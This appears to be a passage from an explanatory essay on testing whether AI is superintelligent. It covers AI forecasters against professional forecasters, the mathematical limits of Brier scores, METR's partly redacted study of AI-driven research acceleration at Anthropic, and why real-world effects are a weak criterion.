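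Metaculus has a better human baseline, because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI programs in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time through luck alone. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question is like giving 61% instead of 50% to what actually happened, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving 50.1%.

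Individual results were slightly better for the people. Four of the ten professionals finished above every program, and six of the top ten places went to professionals, down from nine the season before. Adding more programs didn't help either. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, presumably because it included many bad forecasters.

In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, a program was in first place on 20 August, and programs held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that he now thought AI forecasters were close to human performance, though he had argued the opposite a year earlier. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

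A program could make large profits on prediction markets without forecasting better than the best people, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains. The program can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week, while a person might need hours to find and analyse one. The post relays a startup founder's account of a program that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, but founders whose programs lost money have less reason to talk about it.

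Current evidence suggests that AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and far faster and cheaper. One system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. AI forecasting has improved enormously since 2024, but it doesn't have the large advantage in accuracy that superintelligence requires.

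Less ordinary questions are harder to score. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. One example is a forecast of how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody sees what would have happened if the other had won. An evaluator can check whether such forecasts are consistent with each other, but can score only those whose condition came true.

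### How much room is there above people?

Perhaps the programs have caught up with the best forecasters and will stay at their level, because much better forecasts aren't possible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people are already close to the limit in many domains. AI far outperforms people at chess, but they think it can do so in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In the others, they argued, much of the error is "irreducible" because the events are partly random. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

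The Brier score makes the argument precise. If an event has a true probability $q$ and a forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[B] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term. If $q$ is 0.7, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. No forecaster, however intelligent, could beat the person who says 60% by more than 0.01 on average.

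The weak point is the idea of a "true" probability, which for most events depends on what the forecaster knows. Some of what people call randomness may be information they haven't used. Suppose candidates in a certain position win 70% of the time, and experts can't tell them apart. But half of them have a 95% chance and half have a 45% chance, and the difference shows up in local records that nobody has time to read. A system that reads the records would score about 0.15 on average, well below the 0.21 that looked like the limit.

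There is a simple way to look for unused room, which needs only two sets of forecasts on the same questions. For any outcome $o$,

$$\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}-o\right)^2 = \frac{(p_1-o)^2+(p_2-o)^2}{2} - \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4}$$

The left side is the score of the average of two forecasts, and the first term on the right is their average score. The averaged forecast therefore scores better than the two do on average whenever they differ. If a program and a superforecaster are equally accurate but typically differ by 0.2, averaging their forecasts improves the score by 0.01. On questions where both score about 0.04, that is a quarter of the remaining error, so neither can be at the limit of accuracy. If they nearly always agree, that fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although both could also be missing the same thing.

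Astral Codex Ten treats AI forecasting as a test case for superintelligence in general, and expects a decisive answer within two years. If AI forecasters level off near the best people, other skills may have similar limits. The programs' deficit on Metaculus shrank from 20 points to 1.25 in about a year, and then to 0.26. The last change was well within the noise, so it isn't good evidence of levelling off.

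The argument also exposes a problem with Bostrom's definition. Nobody can greatly exceed a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because a careful adult never loses. If many important domains were like that, no system could greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. An evaluator should therefore estimate how far human performance in a domain can be exceeded before counting a tie against the system. Nobody has a good estimate for forecasting yet.

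### A laboratory that speeds up

AI research is another domain where good judgement takes a long time to show results. One way to test whether AI systems are good at this research is to check whether the companies that use them most are making faster progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

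The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all these numbers together lets us compare two models that never took the same test. METR then compared how fast the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

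Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace.

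The formula also shows why such estimates get harder as models improve. If $\alpha$ is 1 and a model is 5 units above a benchmark's difficulty, it scores 99.3%. Another unit of ability raises the score only to 99.8%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

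### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is believable, since details of a training process are very valuable to rivals, but the removals mean readers have to take much of the argument on trust. They can examine the method behind the 1.9 figure, but not METR's reasons for guessing that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

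METR's work is somewhat more credible because it took no payment from Anthropic, although it did use free computing credits. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

A summary can be accurate and still give readers a very different impression from the full report. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, which could be described as either "not yet 2" or "roughly 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk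 Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that the same change in training may have given OpenAI, and later Anthropic, a one-time speed-up. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants with that. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025.

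Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public data well, but it is harder to judge against evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. It would seem much less plausible if the pace at Anthropic doubled again without a new training method or much more computing power.

### From a faster laboratory to an abler model

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, the rate of progress reflects a company's combined staff, chips and thousands of running copies of several models. Inferring any one model's ability from that rate takes several more steps.

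Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much help the researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted evidence. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and more computing power is another. To double overall progress through algorithms alone, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If the rate of discovery depends equally on research labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $E$, then

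$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{L \times E}$$

If $E$ stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, though people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

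A tenfold speed-up sounds like the work of a superintelligence, but it needn't be. If AI does a share $a$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast as people, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}$$

If a system does nine tenths of the work almost instantly but can't do the last tenth, the work goes ten times as fast, and people still do all of that tenth, which might include deciding what is worth investigating. METR's findings are consistent with such a gap. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described signs that it soon might.

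A small speedup also wouldn't rule out superhuman research ability, because a model better than every researcher alive might barely speed up a laboratory that had no spare chips for its experiments. The acceleration is good evidence that current models are very useful to researchers, but it can't show whether they are better at research than those researchers.

### Research without a quick score

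Finding out whether a model is a better researcher requires having it do research and then judging the results. TasteVal did this only for tasks that can be scored quickly, which excludes most research.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are starting a research organisation that will repeatedly give AI agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In a first trial, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

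This is more direct evidence about research ability than a company's rate of progress, and it suggests the opposite. But it needs a human comparison, because leading machine learning conferences reject most submitted papers. An evaluator should ask how often capable researchers would fail with the same time and budget, and the reviewers shouldn't know who wrote which paper. Better models have also come out since. The gap makes sense, because developers can train a model on millions of problems that a program can mark, but not on millions of research careers.

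### Are effects on the world a criterion?

Some people would skip all these tests and look at what AI has changed. They reason that if machines were far cleverer than people, diseases would be disappearing and the economy would be booming.

Kapoor and colleagues give a good reason to doubt this reasoning, although they are sceptical that superintelligence will rapidly remake society. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They see this delay as a problem to work on and want to know how institutions could shorten it.

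If they are right about the delays, a system can have great ability long before it causes much change. Suppose a system designs a cure for a disease in one afternoon, and regulators approve it eight years later after careful trials. Until then the system affects no patients outside the trials, though it was just as capable on the first day. Factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but the large gains in American manufacturing came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. Bostrom defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so a system could qualify even if nobody used it.

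Large effects don't prove great ability either. The shipping container transformed world trade, and it is a metal box.

The reply about slow adoption can excuse any lack of results. One way to limit this problem is to look at uses that face few barriers. A trading program needs no clinical trial, and an AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training. If a system supposedly far better than people at finance made no more money than good human traders with the same capital and data, slow institutions would be a poor explanation.

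How much the missing effects matter also depends on what someone means by superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues describe a view, common among AI companies' leaders and some of their harshest critics, that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. On that view, if hospitals and economic growth still look ordinary, that is evidence that superintelligence hasn't arrived. It is weak evidence under Bostrom's definition, because a system can be better than people at medicine without having permission to practise it.

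Productivity statistics show the difficulty. Suppose US output per hour grows by 2.1% in a year, which is close to the average since the 1940s. Nobody could tell from that figure what growth would have been without AI. It might have been 2.1% or 1.5%.

Ability in a few fields would hardly affect productivity figures. The United States employs only a few thousand people as mathematicians, in a workforce of more than 160 million, so a system that solved every open problem in mathematics could leave measured productivity unchanged. An unremarkable program that halved the time for tasks that take up 5% of all working hours would raise output per hour by about 2.6%. Growth of 10% a year would be hard to explain without a major change in technology, but that change could be millions of cheap copies of a system no more intelligent than a good clerk.
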